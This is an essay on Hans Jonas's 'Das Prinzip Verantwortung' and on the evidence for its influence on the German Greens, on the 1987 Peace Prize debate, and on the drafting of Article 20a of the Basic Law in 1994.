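# Hans Jonas's influence on German environmental politics and on the constitutional protection of future generations

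## What Jonas argued about duties to future people

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and later taught for two decades at the New School for Social Research in New York. His best-known book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, was published in 1979 and appeared in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In it, Jonas argued that modern technology has given the living a new duty to make sure that human beings go on existing.

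The book was widely read in West Germany, and writers on Jonas often credit him with shaping the country's environmental politics. His influence on the law is harder to determine, particularly on the environmental article that parliament added to the constitution in 1994 and on the constitutional court's climate ruling of 2021. Assessing his influence requires knowing exactly what he claimed, and his claim is odder than the slogan "responsibility for future generations" suggests.

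### The longer reach of action

Jonas set out the core of the argument in a 1972 lecture in Los Angeles and reused passages of it in the book. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) starts from the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. Man ploughs the earth year after year and nets the creatures of the sea, yet the earth stays "unwearied" and the sea never runs out. Jonas reasoned that people who could do nature no lasting harm had no need to answer for it, so ethics dealt with how they treated one another, usually at close range. He found that in all the familiar maxims he considered, including love of one's neighbour, the golden rule and Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, the agent and the other person are "sharers of a common present".

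Jonas thought modern technology had made that framework inadequate. Its effects spread over the whole planet and outlast the people who caused them, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a world its predecessors have already altered. People's power to act also exceeds their ability to predict the consequences. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out about these remote effects, and that ignorance of them is a reason for restraint.

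Jonas was not the first to consider duties to future people. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, points out that Kant already thought it a crime against human nature to stop later generations from deciding matters for themselves. Jonas knew that he had forerunners and discussed earlier kinds of future-oriented ethics in a section of the opening chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He could fairly claim as new the idea that present action might put the very existence of later people in doubt.

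From this he drew his imperative of responsibility: "Act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of ...". The German book adds "on earth". The University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas*, a teaching sheet of extracts, quotes the original phrase from page 36 as "Permanenz echten menschlichen Lebens auf Erden". Jonas also gave other versions, the plainest of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

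The word "genuine" means that bare survival would not satisfy the rule if people survived only as drugged or conditioned creatures. Jonas worried about behaviour control and genetic engineering as much as about pollution. But he never properly defined "genuine". Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, asks who has the authority to say what a true human being is, and sees a risk that the idea turns into ideology.

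Jonas modelled his imperative on Kant's categorical imperative to show the limits of Kant's test. Kant asked whether a person could will the maxim of an action as a universal law without contradiction. Jonas argued that a person could will, without contradiction, that humanity should end, or that the present generation should secure its happiness through the misery of a later one. The duty to future people therefore needs some ground other than consistency.

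Jonas also aimed the new imperative at public policy rather than private conduct. Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, illustrates this limit with an airline pilot, whose responsibility for the passengers ends once the plane has landed safely. Most everyday actions carry similarly limited responsibility. Jonas meant his rule to supplement ordinary morality for actions that bear on the permanence of human life, but he left it rather unclear which actions those are.

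### Fear and the bad prognosis

Applying the imperative requires judging effects that are decades or centuries away. Jonas proposed doing this through a "heuristics of fear", in which people use the best available science to imagine a technology's worst long-term effects and learn from their own fear what needs protecting. He wrote on page 8 that we know what is at stake only when we know *that* it is at stake. This fear takes deliberate effort, because nobody naturally dreads a harm that will fall on strangers in three hundred years.

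The forecasts from this exercise are uncertain, and a government could use that uncertainty as an excuse to carry on. Jonas answered this with the priority of the bad prognosis, the rule that the prophecy of doom deserves more of a hearing than the prophecy of salvation (p. 70). In a passage Nielsen-Sikora quotes from page 81, he went further and reversed Descartes's method. Descartes, looking for certain truth, treated everything doubtful as if it were false, whereas Jonas wanted a doubtful but possible disaster to be treated as certain in decisions of this kind.

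Taken alone, that rule would forbid nearly everything. Jonas applied it only to gambles that would risk the "existence or essence of man as a whole", a phrase quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He allowed that averting the greatest evil might sometimes justify risking everything that other people have, but held that pursuing a great good never could. Since the large ventures of technology mostly aim at improvement, he did not think they justified such a risk (page 79).

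Long-lived nuclear waste shows how this differs from a calculation of expected benefit. Suppose a reactor programme is worth 10 billion euros to people alive now, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking waste a thousand years from now and causing 1,000 billion euros of damage. The expected damage is the probability times the loss, or 1 billion euros, which is only a tenth of the benefit. Economists usually discount future losses as well, and at 2 per cent a year over a thousand years, that 1 billion shrinks to about 2.50 euros.

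Jonas would have rejected the discounting because it reduces the weight of harm to people in the distant future to almost nothing. Whether his rule forbids the programme depends on what the escaped waste would do. If there is a credible forecast that it would make genuine human life impossible, the 1 in 1,000 chance no longer matters and no benefit can outweigh the risk. A leak that poisoned one region's groundwater would be terrible, but humanity would survive it, so the priority of the bad prognosis does not strictly apply. There would still be a more ordinary duty not to injure the people who will live there.

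The rule also gives little help when both options look bad, for instance when giving up reactors means burning more coal. Theis accepts the rule in principle but notes that experts often contradict each other about the consequences of new technology, and that Jonas paid too little attention to what progress might bring. Jonas discussed the advantages of nuclear energy as well as its drawbacks, and he did not oppose technology in general.

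### A duty that nobody can claim

Rights and duties usually come in pairs. My duty not to injure you corresponds to your right not to be injured, and you owe me the same duty. Future people cannot do anything for the living, so our duties to them cannot be reciprocal. Jonas therefore wanted a responsibility independent "of any idea of a right and therefore also of a reciprocity" (p. 84 of the German text and p. 39 of the English, as cited in *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, 2021). He wrote that what does not exist has no claim to exist, and conceded that without religion it might be impossible to justify a duty towards what does not yet exist (p. 36).

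Jonas accepted that future people will have rights, and that these anticipated rights already put a duty on the living. On page 87, which Nielsen-Sikora quotes, he reasoned that later people will exist in any case, and that their existence, for which they did not ask, will then give them the right to accuse us of causing their misfortune. But he denied that anyone has a right to be brought into existence, and that rights alone can account for the whole duty.

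If the living left no descendants, nobody would exist to complain, but Jonas considered that the worst outcome of all. He also didn't trust the happiness of future people as a measure, since contented people might have lost what made them human. He therefore wrote on page 91 (page 43 in English) that we are, strictly speaking, responsible "not to the future human individuals but to the Idea of Man". Chernilo quotes a related passage from page 37 of the translation, on "an unconditional duty for mankind to exist". Jonas held that an individual may in some circumstances have a right to commit suicide but humanity never does, and that no one could obtain later people's consent to their own non-existence.

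Jonas argued that the Idea of Man obliges us because human beings are the only creatures known to us who can bear responsibility. If they disappeared, responsibility would disappear with them, so he held that the first duty of anyone who has it is to ensure that there will be others who can have it.

He found his models in parents and statesmen, whose responsibility is also one-sided. An infant has promised its parents nothing and can give nothing back, yet they must look after the whole child, without interruption, until it can look after itself. Chernilo quotes Jonas calling this "the only class of fully selfless behavior supplied by nature". The statesman's role is more artificial, because he seeks office and takes responsibility for strangers through institutions. But Jonas thought this responsibility also covers the whole of life and extends into the future. Unlike a child, a society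 never grows up, so the statesman's task has no natural end, and Jonas asked him to do nothing that would prevent people like him from appearing again (page 214). Theis finds the political part so general that it is trivial in places. The comparison with parents also contributed to the charge of authoritarianism, because children do not decide what is good for them.

Jonas told the Los Angeles audience that "the non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless". He doubted that representative government, which answers to present interests, could make up for this.

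Jonas argued that the duty to people includes preserving nature, because humanity needs a habitable planet to last. He added (p. 245) that we also owe care to the earth's abundance of life for its own sake. A little later, though, he wrote that nature must give way to the higher dignity of man, an ambiguity that Theis notes.

### From "is" to "ought"

Most of Jonas's critics have attacked the foundation of his theory, which deliberately derives what ought to be from what is. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about how things are do not yield conclusions about how they ought to be, and G. E. Moore criticized a related error in 1903 as the "naturalistic fallacy". Jonas argued that purpose exists in nature because living things have purposes, if only that of staying alive. He held that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and infinitely better than a world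 without any. In his view, such a good carries a demand to exist, which becomes an "ought" once there is a will that can recognize it. His example was the newborn, whose mere breathing, he argued, obliges those around it to take care of it.

The weak point in Jonas's argument is his claim that purpose is better than purposelessness. He made it an axiom and admitted in a footnote that it had something of an *argumentum ad hominem*, because it relies on a preference his readers already have. Theis concludes that Jonas never proved it. The example of the newborn does not prove it either. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no call to care for the child, in which case the intuition is not universal.

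Jonas replied that his opponents rely on metaphysics too. He argued that their view of being as neutral, with value coming from outside it, is a modern theory about reality that nobody has proved either. In *Defending Hans Jonas’ Environmental Ethics*, Schmidt (2013) holds that most of the standard objections are less sound than their proponents claim, but grants that the justification is "a bit weak". That seems fair, because Jonas's reply shows that critics cannot refute him just by defining being as neutral, without giving anyone a reason to accept the axiom.

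Jonas's philosophical groundwork matters less to his influence than one might expect. Theis distinguishes a strong reading, which includes the whole doctrine of being, from a weak one, which keeps only the warnings about technology and the imperative about the future. A member of parliament could adopt that imperative without having any view about purposes in nature. Jonas himself attributed the book's effect to a general feeling that something might be going wrong with humanity, not to its philosophical groundwork.

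### The legal terms and the evidence

Germany's constitution is the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*) of 1949. Amending it requires two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag, the elected federal parliament, and the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. The Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe can strike down statutes that violate the Basic Law.

A person can enforce a fundamental right before the Federal Constitutional Court. A state objective (*Staatszielbestimmung*) binds the state to pursue a goal but gives no individual a right to sue. Article 20a, the environmental provision of 1994, is a state objective, so it roughly resembles Jonas's duty, which binds the living without giving future people a claim against them. This resemblance is little evidence by itself of Jonas's influence, because German lawyers were already describing the welfare-state clause of 1949 in such terms when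 his book came out.

The best evidence of influence is a speech, bill, report or judgment that names Jonas or his book. Even a named citation shows only that the speaker had him in mind, since a politician may quote a philosopher to lend weight to a decision already made. Borrowed wording is weaker evidence. A distinctive phrase such as "permanence of genuine human life" or "heuristics of fear" may appear without his name, and the writer may have picked it up second-hand.

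The weakest grade is a parallel idea, a similar thought that may have another source. "Responsibility for the future" belongs here because the phrase was in use before Jonas's book. Nielsen-Sikora quotes the philosopher Georg Picht, who wrote in 1969 that scientific civilisation was forcing humanity to take responsibility for its future history. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* brought the warning about a finite planet to a wide public.

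Much of what people say about Jonas falls short of all three. In its description of *Hans Jonas's Ethic of Responsibility* (2013), the publisher says he had a "tremendous impact on the German Green Party". That may be true, but it needs a party programme, a speech or a motion to support it.

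## The Greens, the environmental movement and the Bundestag in the 1980s

*Das Prinzip Verantwortung* appeared in December 1979, and the Greens founded their national party in Karlsruhe on 12 and 13 January 1980. The timing helped the book, but it also limits how much the book can have contributed to the party's founding, because the party grew out of protests that had begun about ten years earlier.

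### A difficult book finds readers

Mende (2012), in *Von der »Anti-Parteien-Partei« zur »ökologischen Reformpartei«*, traces the Greens back to the protest movements of the late 1960s and especially to the fight over nuclear power. In 1977 that fight turned violent at Brokdorf, Grohnde and Kalkar, and some activists decided that they would achieve more in parliament than by protesting at building sites. Local "green", "colourful" and "alternative" lists were contesting elections before Jonas's book was published. The national party entered the Bundestag in March 1983.

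Jonas supplied reasons to people who were already alarmed. Theis writes that his book resonated with the growing awareness of ecological and nuclear dangers, or was its "theoretical godfather".

*Das Prinzip Verantwortung* was an unlikely success. Dries (2023), in *Primadonnendämmerung*, calls it academic in construction and often *altfränkisch* (quaintly old-fashioned) in style, a word that Jonas's friend Günther Anders had already used of it. Even so, it immediately made Jonas famous in environmental circles. A library catalogue describes a 1980 printing (Jonas, 1980) as the "6th to 10th thousand", so the publisher had printed about 10,000 copies within roughly a year. Sales may have been lower, but this is a large print run for 423 pages of moral philosophy. The press also noticed the book. Archivportal-D, an online catalogue of German archives, lists among Jonas's papers an article from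 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 14/15 June 1980, a review from the *Salzburger Nachrichten* of the week before and a script for a broadcast on Hessischer Rundfunk.

The book's best-known reader was Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor until 1982. In a conversation with Jonas published in 1990 as *Das Prinzip Verantwortung in der technisch-industriellen Welt*, the questioner credited much of the book's fame to "the then chancellor", who had announced that he was taking it on holiday to the Brahmsee, the lake in Schleswig-Holstein where Schmidt had a house. The anecdote is undated but must date from 1980 to 1982. Jonas's papers also contain an undated newspaper cutting about Schmidt that mentions Jonas. Schmidt probably did recommend the book in public, but neither source shows what he took from it, and he remained a supporter of nuclear power.

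The philosopher Vittorio Hösle, who built on Jonas's ethics in the 1990s, thought Jonas's biography had also contributed to the book's success. According to Nielsen-Sikora's survey of Jonas's reception, Hösle believed that Germans who read a Jewish émigré could feel they were helping to make amends for German crimes. He gave more weight to the book's content, and added that its attack on the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch had helped it succeed more quickly.

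### What the Greens could use and what they had to skip

Writers who connect Jonas with the early Greens tend to do so in general terms. Dries speaks of a green milieu that Jonas inspired, and Theis says the book became a reference work for the environmental movement. Neither cites a party programme, speech or motion as evidence. The firmest specific link between the party and the book dates from 2020, when Suhrkamp reissued it with an afterword by Robert Habeck, then co-leader of the Greens. As Dries notes, the cover imitated the lettering and colours of the party's early years, and the edition came out in time for the party's fortieth birthday. The edition is good evidence of how Habeck and the publisher saw the connection in 2020, but the book's influence on the party in the 1980s remains unproven.

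Jonas certainly had an audience among the founders of the Greens, partly because they agreed on little else. Mende describes a membership that ranged from conservative advocates of nature protection to remnants of communist cadre groups, under the slogan "not right, not left, but ahead". She quotes a report on a delegates' meeting in Offenbach in November 1979, where elderly men with ties and gold pins listened to the East German dissident Rudolf Bahro explain his communist convictions. The followers of Herbert Gruhl, who had left the Christian Democrats, sat in the same hall as feminists and young socialists.

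Jonas could appeal to people on both the right and the left. Hösle observed that conservatives found their worries confirmed in his criticism of Bloch, and the left found theirs in his ecology. A conservationist could read him as a defender of inherited limits, and an opponent of nuclear power could adopt his rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis without accepting the rest of his philosophy.

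This is presumably what Theis means when he says that the movement read the book "selectively". The part on Bloch was the hardest for the left to accept. Jonas chose his title as an answer to Bloch's main work, *The Principle of Hope*. Bloch had looked forward to a society in which technology, freed from capitalism, would reconcile human beings with nature. Jonas thought this vision kept the most dangerous part of capitalism, its belief in unlimited technical power, and added the promise of a new kind of human being.

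Spaemann (1987) argues in *Laudatio* that technocrats and radical emancipators both assumed growth could continue without limit and eventually abolish scarcity, and that the Marxists had merely followed this assumption to its conclusion. On this reading, Jonas opposed the idea of utopia itself, whether on the left or in business.

The Greens had given up much of the old faith in progress, so their conflict with Jonas was only partial. But Mende says the citizens' initiatives of the 1970s replaced that faith with the "concrete utopia" (Bloch's phrase) of living by their own values here and now. Jonas wanted politics to prevent the worst and had little interest in alternative ways of life as previews of a better society.

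Jonas also fitted badly with the Greens on the issue of peace. Petra Kelly, one of the party's best-known founders, told *Der Spiegel* in June 1982 that she wanted a "fundamental anti-war party". Spaemann remarked with approval that Jonas had stayed out of the peace rhetoric of those years and had even suspected that nuclear war was not the hardest threat to master.

The party had other philosophical sources. *From Companionship with Nature to Green Growth* (Matero 2023) finds that the early Greens in Germany and Finland drew on a radical eco-philosophy that rejected materialism, economic growth as a goal and the human domination of nature. Jonas shared some of this, but he put humanity's survival first and gave human dignity precedence over nature. Early Green calls for limits to growth for the sake of later generations may therefore owe nothing to him, and they count only as parallel ideas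 unless they use his name or his phrases.

### What the other parties are said to have done with him

The boldest claims concern the Bundestag and come from the publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, of a volume in the critical edition of Jonas's works. According to the synopsis, members of the Bundestag argued over how to interpret his principle of responsibility, and the leading Social Democrats Hans-Jochen Vogel, Volker Hauff and Helmut Schmidt "spelled out" his ethics. It also says that Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the Liberal foreign minister, adopted his theses in a policy for "citizens of the earth", and that the federal presidents since Richard von Weizsäcker have cited him as their chief authority for a responsible policy towards the planet.

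The synopsis gives no sitting, date or quotation for any of these claims. They may all be true, since the men were in office or in parliament at the right time and the publisher of a scholarly edition has more reason than most to know. But the wording is ambiguous. To "spell out" an ethics might mean quoting Jonas by name in a speech, or saying something about the future that an editor later found similar to his ideas. It is also unclear whether Genscher himself acknowledged adopting Jonas's theses or the editors judged that he had.

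The claim that the Bundestag debated Jonas's principle still needs a specific citation, which should be easy to find because the Bundestag publishes a verbatim record of every sitting. The claims about the presidents also need citations, and their speeches are public too. There is slightly better evidence that Schmidt took Jonas's work on holiday, but this doesn't show that it influenced his policies.

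There is firmer evidence from a parliamentary setting outside Germany. A German-language paper on genetic manipulation among the documents of the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, names "the philosopher Hans Jonas" and adapts his imperative. The paper's version tells people to act so that the consequences do not destroy the possibility of "meaningful" human life, where Jonas wrote "genuine".

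The paper departs from Jonas more in its reasoning than in its wording. It argues that long-term forecasts are seldom possible but that action is necessary anyway, and so it calls for constant feedback between actions and their consequences. This is closer to trial and error than to Jonas's most demanding rule, that a credible forecast of ultimate disaster should stop an undertaking before anyone tries it. The paper brings his ideas into a debate about biotechnology without that rule.

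The best-documented contact between Jonas and the Social Democrats is the 1990 book that contains the Brahmsee story. Björn Engholm, then premier of Schleswig-Holstein, wrote its introduction with the political scientist Wilfried Röhrich and supplied the closing words to its discussion of ethics and politics. The book also included the conversation between Jonas, the philosopher Reinhard Löw and others, and essays by the theologian Hans Küng and by Karl-Otto Apel, who wanted to ground responsibility in the rules of rational argument rather than metaphysics.

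A decade after publication, the first question to Jonas was why he had attacked Bloch, and utopias in general, so sharply, when the utopias of Plato, Thomas More and Campanella had not always had a bad name in philosophy. The volume shows that a leading Social Democrat took Jonas seriously as a partner in discussion, but it does not connect him with a particular law or party decision.

### The Peace Prize speech of 1987

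In 1987 the German Book Trade gave Jonas its Peace Prize, one of the country's most prominent cultural awards. At the ceremony, Jonas and the man who gave the speech in his honor used his work in quite different ways.

Robert Spaemann, a Catholic philosopher, presented Jonas as a defender of the normality of life against three hundred years of utopian thinking. He took from Jonas the rule that where there is a threat of large and irreversible damage to life, "in doubt, for freedom" must give way to "in doubt, for life", and those who want to act must prove that the action is harmless. He accepted that this meant removing suspected causes of environmental disasters before science had settled the matter. Greens could have agreed with this much, but Spaemann also described artificial fertilisation as an attack on the human form and said that anyone not alarmed by 200,000 abortions a year could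 not claim to have grasped the idea of responsibility. Jonas had used the helpless infant as his model of obligation, and Spaemann extended it to the unborn child. Jonas did not address this point in his reply.

Jonas's speech, "Technology, Freedom and Duty", opened with the dying Faust in Goethe's play, who imagines a free people living on land won from the sea and rushing together to close every gap in the dyke. Jonas reversed the image, saying that the dangerous flood now rises inside the dyke and pours outwards, so that "we must protect the ocean from us more than ourselves from the ocean". He thought this slow damage to nature was harder to avoid than war, because people can choose not to start a war but must keep using technology to live.

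Jonas argued that the rich industrial countries should make the sacrifices, because they had let loose the "technological colossus" and were still its main beneficiaries. He thought it would be "obscene" to preach care for the environment to the hungry. Since the power of technology is collective, he reasoned, only collective power, which in the end means political power, can restrain it. In a parliamentary democracy that power comes from the voters, and Jonas doubted that majorities would voluntarily choose "selfless far-sightedness" over their present comforts.

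His remedies were more modest than his diagnosis. He hoped first that a growing number of independent experts would educate the public and put pressure on governments. In the long run, he said, this would not be enough, and the agreement they achieved would have to be written into constitutional law. He wanted parliament, rather than the market, to decide on new technologies that might have irreversible effects on later generations. Approval would require a special procedure with long moratoria and qualified majorities. The constitution would protect "the basic duties of the whole towards the future" alongside individual rights, and in this field anything the law did not expressly permit would be forbidden.

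The proposal was striking in the year the Greens introduced their own environmental amendment in the Bundestag, and it turns the priority of the bad prognosis into a rule of procedure. Jonas did not claim it as his own. He said that he was inexperienced in constitutional matters and that someone qualified, whom he did not name, had told him such provisions were conceivable. The synopsis at Blackwell's lists Ernst Benda, a Christian Democrat and former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, among the people with whom Jonas discussed his ethics, but this makes Benda only a possible source. In any case, Jonas borrowed the idea from a constitutional expert, which complicates the usual account of a philosopher who influenced the lawyers.

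Jonas also recognized that the procedure would achieve little. It would cover new inventions but not the damage already under way, which came from ordinary consumption and the economy that served it. He admitted that he did not know how to change that without causing mass unemployment, and he left the question to economists. He expected the solution to restrict some market freedom, but not political freedom.

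Jonas placed some of his hope in fear, saying that Chernobyl and the dying forests had already influenced most people more than all the preaching of abstract foresight. Nielsen-Sikora quotes a later interview in which he still had "a certain hope in education through catastrophes". He thought such shocks might even unite the capitalist West and the communist East against a common danger. At the close, he partly reconciled his view with Bloch's, arguing that responsibility and hope were compatible as long as people hoped for a habitable world and a decent survival instead of an earthly paradise.

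### The spectre of tyranny

By 1987 Jonas had to defend himself against the charge of recommending dictatorship. The charge goes back to *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where he compared how well communist and capitalist states could restrain technology. He argued that a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny has an advantage in principle, because it can impose sacrifices that voters would refuse. He did not conclude that communism deserved support, since he thought it was at least as devoted to technology and abundance as capitalism. He also asked whether an elite might have to mislead the public for its own good. Nielsen-Sikora reports that Hösle called Jonas's critique of Marxist ideology a grandiose "mixture of Platonism and Machiavellianism".

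When Jonas wrote, others already doubted that democracies could cope with the scarcity they expected. In a 1976 article, he explicitly referred to *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), in which the economist Robert Heilbroner expressed this doubt.

In the Frankfurt speech, Jonas replied that readers had mistaken his warning about a threatening "spectre of tyranny" for a recommendation. He argued that extreme situations leave no room for the slow procedures of democracy, so people must not let things go that far. He said that political freedom is historically rare and that a society can forfeit it. When he called for experts to educate the public, he added that he was not, "God forbid", thinking of charismatic leaders.

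The reply is sincere and fits the rest of the speech, where every remedy passes through public opinion or parliament, but it does not fully answer the charge. The danger is avoided if democracies act in time, yet Jonas had just explained why majorities were unlikely to do so. If they didn't, he could only hope that smaller disasters would frighten people soon enough. Spaemann's address shows how easily the argument could go wrong. He said that the conditions of human survival "are not subject to a vote", which is true of the climate and the soil but not of the measures to protect them. He did concede that nobody has privileged access to those conditions and that people must discuss them.

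The philosopher Hans Blumenberg, once an admirer and correspondent of Jonas, raised related objections in texts and notes collected in the 2022 edition of their letters. As Dries summarises them, Blumenberg suspected a concealed elitism in calls for a return to simple life, since a few can live simply only because most people do not. He thought that a politics of ultimate survival could make its followers "capable of anything". He also argued that the living have a claim to the conditions of survival, so consideration for the future cannot be their only principle. In his view, holding back technology might itself lead to disaster, through a collapse into a war of all against all.

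Blumenberg's sharpest objection concerned warnings of disaster. A prophet of doom can claim to have been right if the disaster comes, and to have prevented it if it does not. Each false alarm makes people less likely to believe a serious warning later, so Blumenberg wanted an ethics that also protects the credibility of warnings. This is a stronger objection to Jonas's rule than the one about dictatorship, because the rule favours pessimists in every dispute and gives them nothing to lose by exaggerating. Jonas's requirement that forecasts be credible limits this problem somewhat, but he never said how credible they had to be. Dries replies that Blumenberg's confidence in progress no longer looks justified, since warnings about climate change rest on overwhelming scientific evidence and not on a fascination with the apocalypse.

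### A paperback at Lützerath

The climate movement has since rediscovered Jonas as what Dries calls a kind of green Herbert Marcuse. Marcuse was the philosopher whom the student protesters of the 1960s took up. The most visible moment came in early 2023, when the activist Luisa Neubauer held the Suhrkamp paperback up to the cameras at Lützerath. The energy company RWE was clearing this Rhineland hamlet, not far from Jonas's home town of Mönchengladbach, to mine lignite. In *Mehr als nur ein Philosoph der Verantwortung*, Nielsen-Sikora reads the gesture as both a symbolic appeal and a criticism of the politicians.

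It is plainly a named citation, although it used the book's cover and not its argument. The politicians in question included Greens. A few months earlier Robert Habeck, by then federal minister for economic affairs, had agreed with RWE that the company would stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years ahead of schedule, and that it could mine the coal under Lützerath.

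## Article 20a of the Basic Law, 1994

The Basic Law of 1949 did not originally oblige the state to protect the environment. Parliament added that duty in 1994, fifteen years after *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* appeared, and said that the state bears it "also in responsibility for the future generations". The phrase came out of more than ten years of drafts and votes in which more immediate sources than Jonas were available, although it resembles his language.

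### The drafts of the 1980s

Proposals to put the environment into the constitution are older than Jonas's book. The liberal Free Democrats (FDP) called in 1971 for a right to an environment fit for human beings, as Uwe Barschel (1984) later recalled. Baden-Württemberg extended its state constitution in 1976 to cover the natural foundations of life. Barschel, the Christian Democratic premier of Schleswig-Holstein, gave *Verfassungsrang für den Umweltschutz* as a lecture in Kiel in May 1984 to support a federal amendment. A commission of experts that the federal government had set up in 1981 had recently proposed one. The commission wanted to add a statement to Article 20, which defines Germany as a democratic and social federal state, that the republic also protects culture and the natural foundations of human life.

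Barschel thought existing law left a gap. The Basic Law already protected life, health and property, so people could object to pollution that made them ill, but not to the loss of a forest if it harmed none of these. He nevertheless opposed an enforceable right to a clean environment, because judges would then have to settle conflicts between the economy and nature, which he thought was the responsibility of parliaments. He also objected that somebody in Schleswig-Holstein might even go to court over the Black Forest. He preferred a state objective that would bind all three branches of government and give the environment the same rank as other public aims.

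He also wanted it in a new Article 20a rather than in Article 20. No amendment may touch the principles in Article 20, and he thought that only principles that Germany's recent history had shown to be indispensable should have that protection. His draft began by placing the natural foundations of human life under "the special protection of the state".

Barschel did not cite Jonas. He relied on the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, on the constitutions of Switzerland, Greece, Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands, and on Thomas Aquinas, who held that human beings were creatures answerable to their creator for how they treated other creatures. Barschel reached conclusions similar to Jonas's from a nearly opposite account of history. He argued that Europeans came to believe that nature was inexhaustible only after the discovery of America, whereas Jonas had found that belief already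 in Sophocles.

The Social Democrats (SPD) twice introduced almost the same sentence in the Bundestag, without the word "human". The governing Christian Democrats and FDP responded with a version that kept the word and left the details to ordinary statutes. None of these bills won the necessary two-thirds majority, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Gemeinsamen Verfassungskommission* (1993), the report of a later constitutional commission.

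### The Greens' bill of 1987

The Greens wanted much more. Their bill of 4 August 1987, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur verfassungsrechtlichen Verankerung des Umweltschutzes als Grundrecht* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1987), combined a fundamental right with a state objective. Everyone would have a right to the preservation of their natural foundations of life and to protection from significant damage to their natural environment. Property owners would have to use their property in ways that served those foundations too. Ecological concerns would take precedence over economic ones where there was a threat of significant damage.

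The Greens gave a practical reason for wanting the fundamental right. German administrative courts generally hear only people whose own rights are at stake, and the party pointed out that conservation law, chemicals law and much of planning law gave individuals no such rights. Authorities could therefore ignore these laws without anyone being able to sue, and a state objective alone would not change that.

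The state objective was to protect the environment both as the foundation of human life and "for its own sake". The Greens argued that the Basic Law dated from a period when everything seemed feasible and work and technology seemed able to solve every problem. Since then, they wrote, forests had been dying and radiation had threatened the continued existence of all life. People would have no future if they kept destroying the nature they lived from, but nature also had to stop being a mere object of exploitation. The party described it as an indivisible whole and called for a new valuation of nature itself.

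The Greens asserted nature's value in their bill but gave little argument for it. Jonas had offered an argument based on the purposes of living things, which they did not use. The bill mentions neither Jonas nor future generations. Its most philosophical line, that nature is the "extended body" of the human being, is closer to the young Marx, who called nature man's inorganic body. The precedence the bill gives ecology only loosely resembles Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis, because "significant damage" is a far lower threshold than a threat to humanity's existence.

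### Two disputes in the Joint Constitutional Commission

German unification reopened the question when the Unification Treaty of August 1990 recommended that parliament consider adding state objectives to the Basic Law. The Bundestag and Bundesrat set up a Joint Constitutional Commission of 64 members, half from each house, which needed a two-thirds majority for any recommendation. All the main parties now accepted that environmental protection belonged in the constitution, but two old disagreements remained.

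The parties disagreed first over whether to protect nature for its own sake. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies (CDU/CSU) argued that the Basic Law begins with human dignity and makes the human being the measure of everything the state does, so the environment could not have equal standing. The SPD replied that a text limited to human interests would favor current ones, such as business and transport, whenever someone weighed them against nature. The FDP said it could accept a text without the reference to humans.

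The other dispute was over the role of ordinary legislation. The CDU/CSU wanted the article to state that statutes would determine what protection required. It argued that only parliament could balance the environment against growth, jobs, housing and energy, and feared that judges would otherwise make environmental policy case by case. The SPD called this clause a "brake block". It objected that the welfare-state principle had no such restriction and that an objective whose meaning depended on the current majority would be second-class.

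Negotiators reached a compromise that dropped both the reference to humans and the SPD's word "special", and placed the duty "within the framework of the constitutional order". The compromise narrowly failed in February 1993. Rupert Scholz, the commission's Christian Democratic co-chairman, had proposed it. He stepped aside as chairman until early March to clear up the matter with the leadership of his parliamentary group. The commission tried again in July.

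| Proposal | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise text | 11 February 1993 | 41 | 21 | 1 |
| CDU/CSU: statutes regulate the details | 11 February 1993 | 27 | 33 | 2 |
| Bavaria: the state protects nature through its statutory order | 11 February 1993 | 22 | 35 | 4 |
| Hesse: special protection, and special regard for future generations | 11 February 1993 | 26 | 28 | 6 |
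| CDU/CSU: final text, but binding officials and judges to statutes alone | 1 July 1993 | 25 | 32 | 2 |
| Final text | 1 July 1993 | 43 | 14 | 3 |

In its motion, Hesse asked for respect for "the vital interests of future generations". The motion failed, but the text that succeeded in July also referred to future generations.

### What the article says

As adopted in 1994, Article 20a requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, also out of responsibility for future generations. The state must do this within the constitutional order, through legislation and, in accordance with statute and law, through the executive and the judiciary. *Art. 20a*, a legal commentary (Epiney, 2018), gives the current version, which also protects "the animals", words Parliament added in 2002.

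Article 20a places the duty on the state. Bremen had suggested that individual freedom should also end where it damages the natural foundations of life. Another proposal would have required the use of property to serve a common good that included protecting those foundations. The negotiators saw no majority for either. The commission also stated that nobody could use the article to sue for a particular environmental decision or benefit.

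The commission gave two reasons for the reference to future generations. The reference confirms that state objectives are directed at the future, as they already were, and it stresses that the natural foundations of life are of existential importance to later generations as well as to the living.

The phrase "natural foundations of life" leaves open whose life is meant. The SPD could read it as protecting nature itself, while the negotiators noted that the constitutional order would still bring human interests "very strongly" into play. The phrase did not cover the suffering of individual animals, although more than 170,000 petitions had asked for animal protection. Opponents of a separate clause on animals worried about where such protection would stop, and someone raised the prospect of equal treatment for tapeworms and three-hundred-year-old oaks. The clause received 33 votes to 19, short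 of the two-thirds majority it needed.

The reference to the constitutional order gives the environment the same rank as other constitutional principles, so the state must weigh it against them and need not always put nature first. The words "through legislation" give parliament the main task of deciding what protection involves. Officials and judges must follow its statutes, but they must also consider the environment when they interpret vague legal terms or exercise discretion. Some CDU/CSU members voted against the text because they feared that the words "and law" after "statute" would let judges decide what protection involves after all.

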